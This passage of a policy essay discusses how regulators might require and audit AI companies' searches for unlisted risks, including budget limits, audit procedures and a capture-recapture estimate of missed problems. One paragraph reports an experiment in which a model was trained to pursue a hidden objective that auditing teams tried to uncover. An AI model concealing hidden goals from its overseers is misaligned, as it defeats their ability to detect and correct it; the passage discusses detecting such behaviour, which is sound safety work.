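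Vague duties also leave room for bias. A regulator could treat one company's judgement as adequate and a similar judgement by its competitor as careless, and neither company would know beforehand what the rule required. Searching for unlisted risks also takes staff away from other work. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sorting risks by severity lets companies put their resources where the danger is greatest, and warns against becoming "overly speculative". The supervision of Northern Rock shows that new duties can squeeze out basic ones when staff are short of time. Staff who spend a month on unlikely new harms might leave a test for biological weapons unfinished.

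The cost is a reason to limit the search, for example to a fixed share of a company's testing budget, say 10%. It is a weaker reason not to search at all, particularly once further work on the listed hazards yields little.

Auditing the search is also easier than it looks, because an auditor can check how it was done without knowing what it should find. Financial auditors routinely test whether a company has good procedures for catching fraud without knowing in advance which frauds exist. An AI auditor could ask who searched, how long they had, whether they could choose what to investigate and whether they tested groups of agents as well as single ones. The auditor could also require a written decision on every finding within a fixed time, whether to set a limit, study the hazard further or dismiss it with reasons. Such a rule would have helped the NRC inspector who raised the alarm about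 Davis-Besse.

An auditor can also test how good a search is by hiding something for the searchers to find. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. The result suggests that such access matters a great deal, and an auditor could make it a specific requirement.

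Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the problems the first team found, so it may have found about half of all the problems there are. In that case there would be about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about four would remain.

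Ecologists use this method to count fish, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain in a program. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every problem is about equally easy to find. AI testers often have similar training and read the same papers, so they may overlook the same things. If the teams had nine findings in common instead of six, the estimated total would fall to about 13. They would also have found 13 problems, so almost none would appear to be left.
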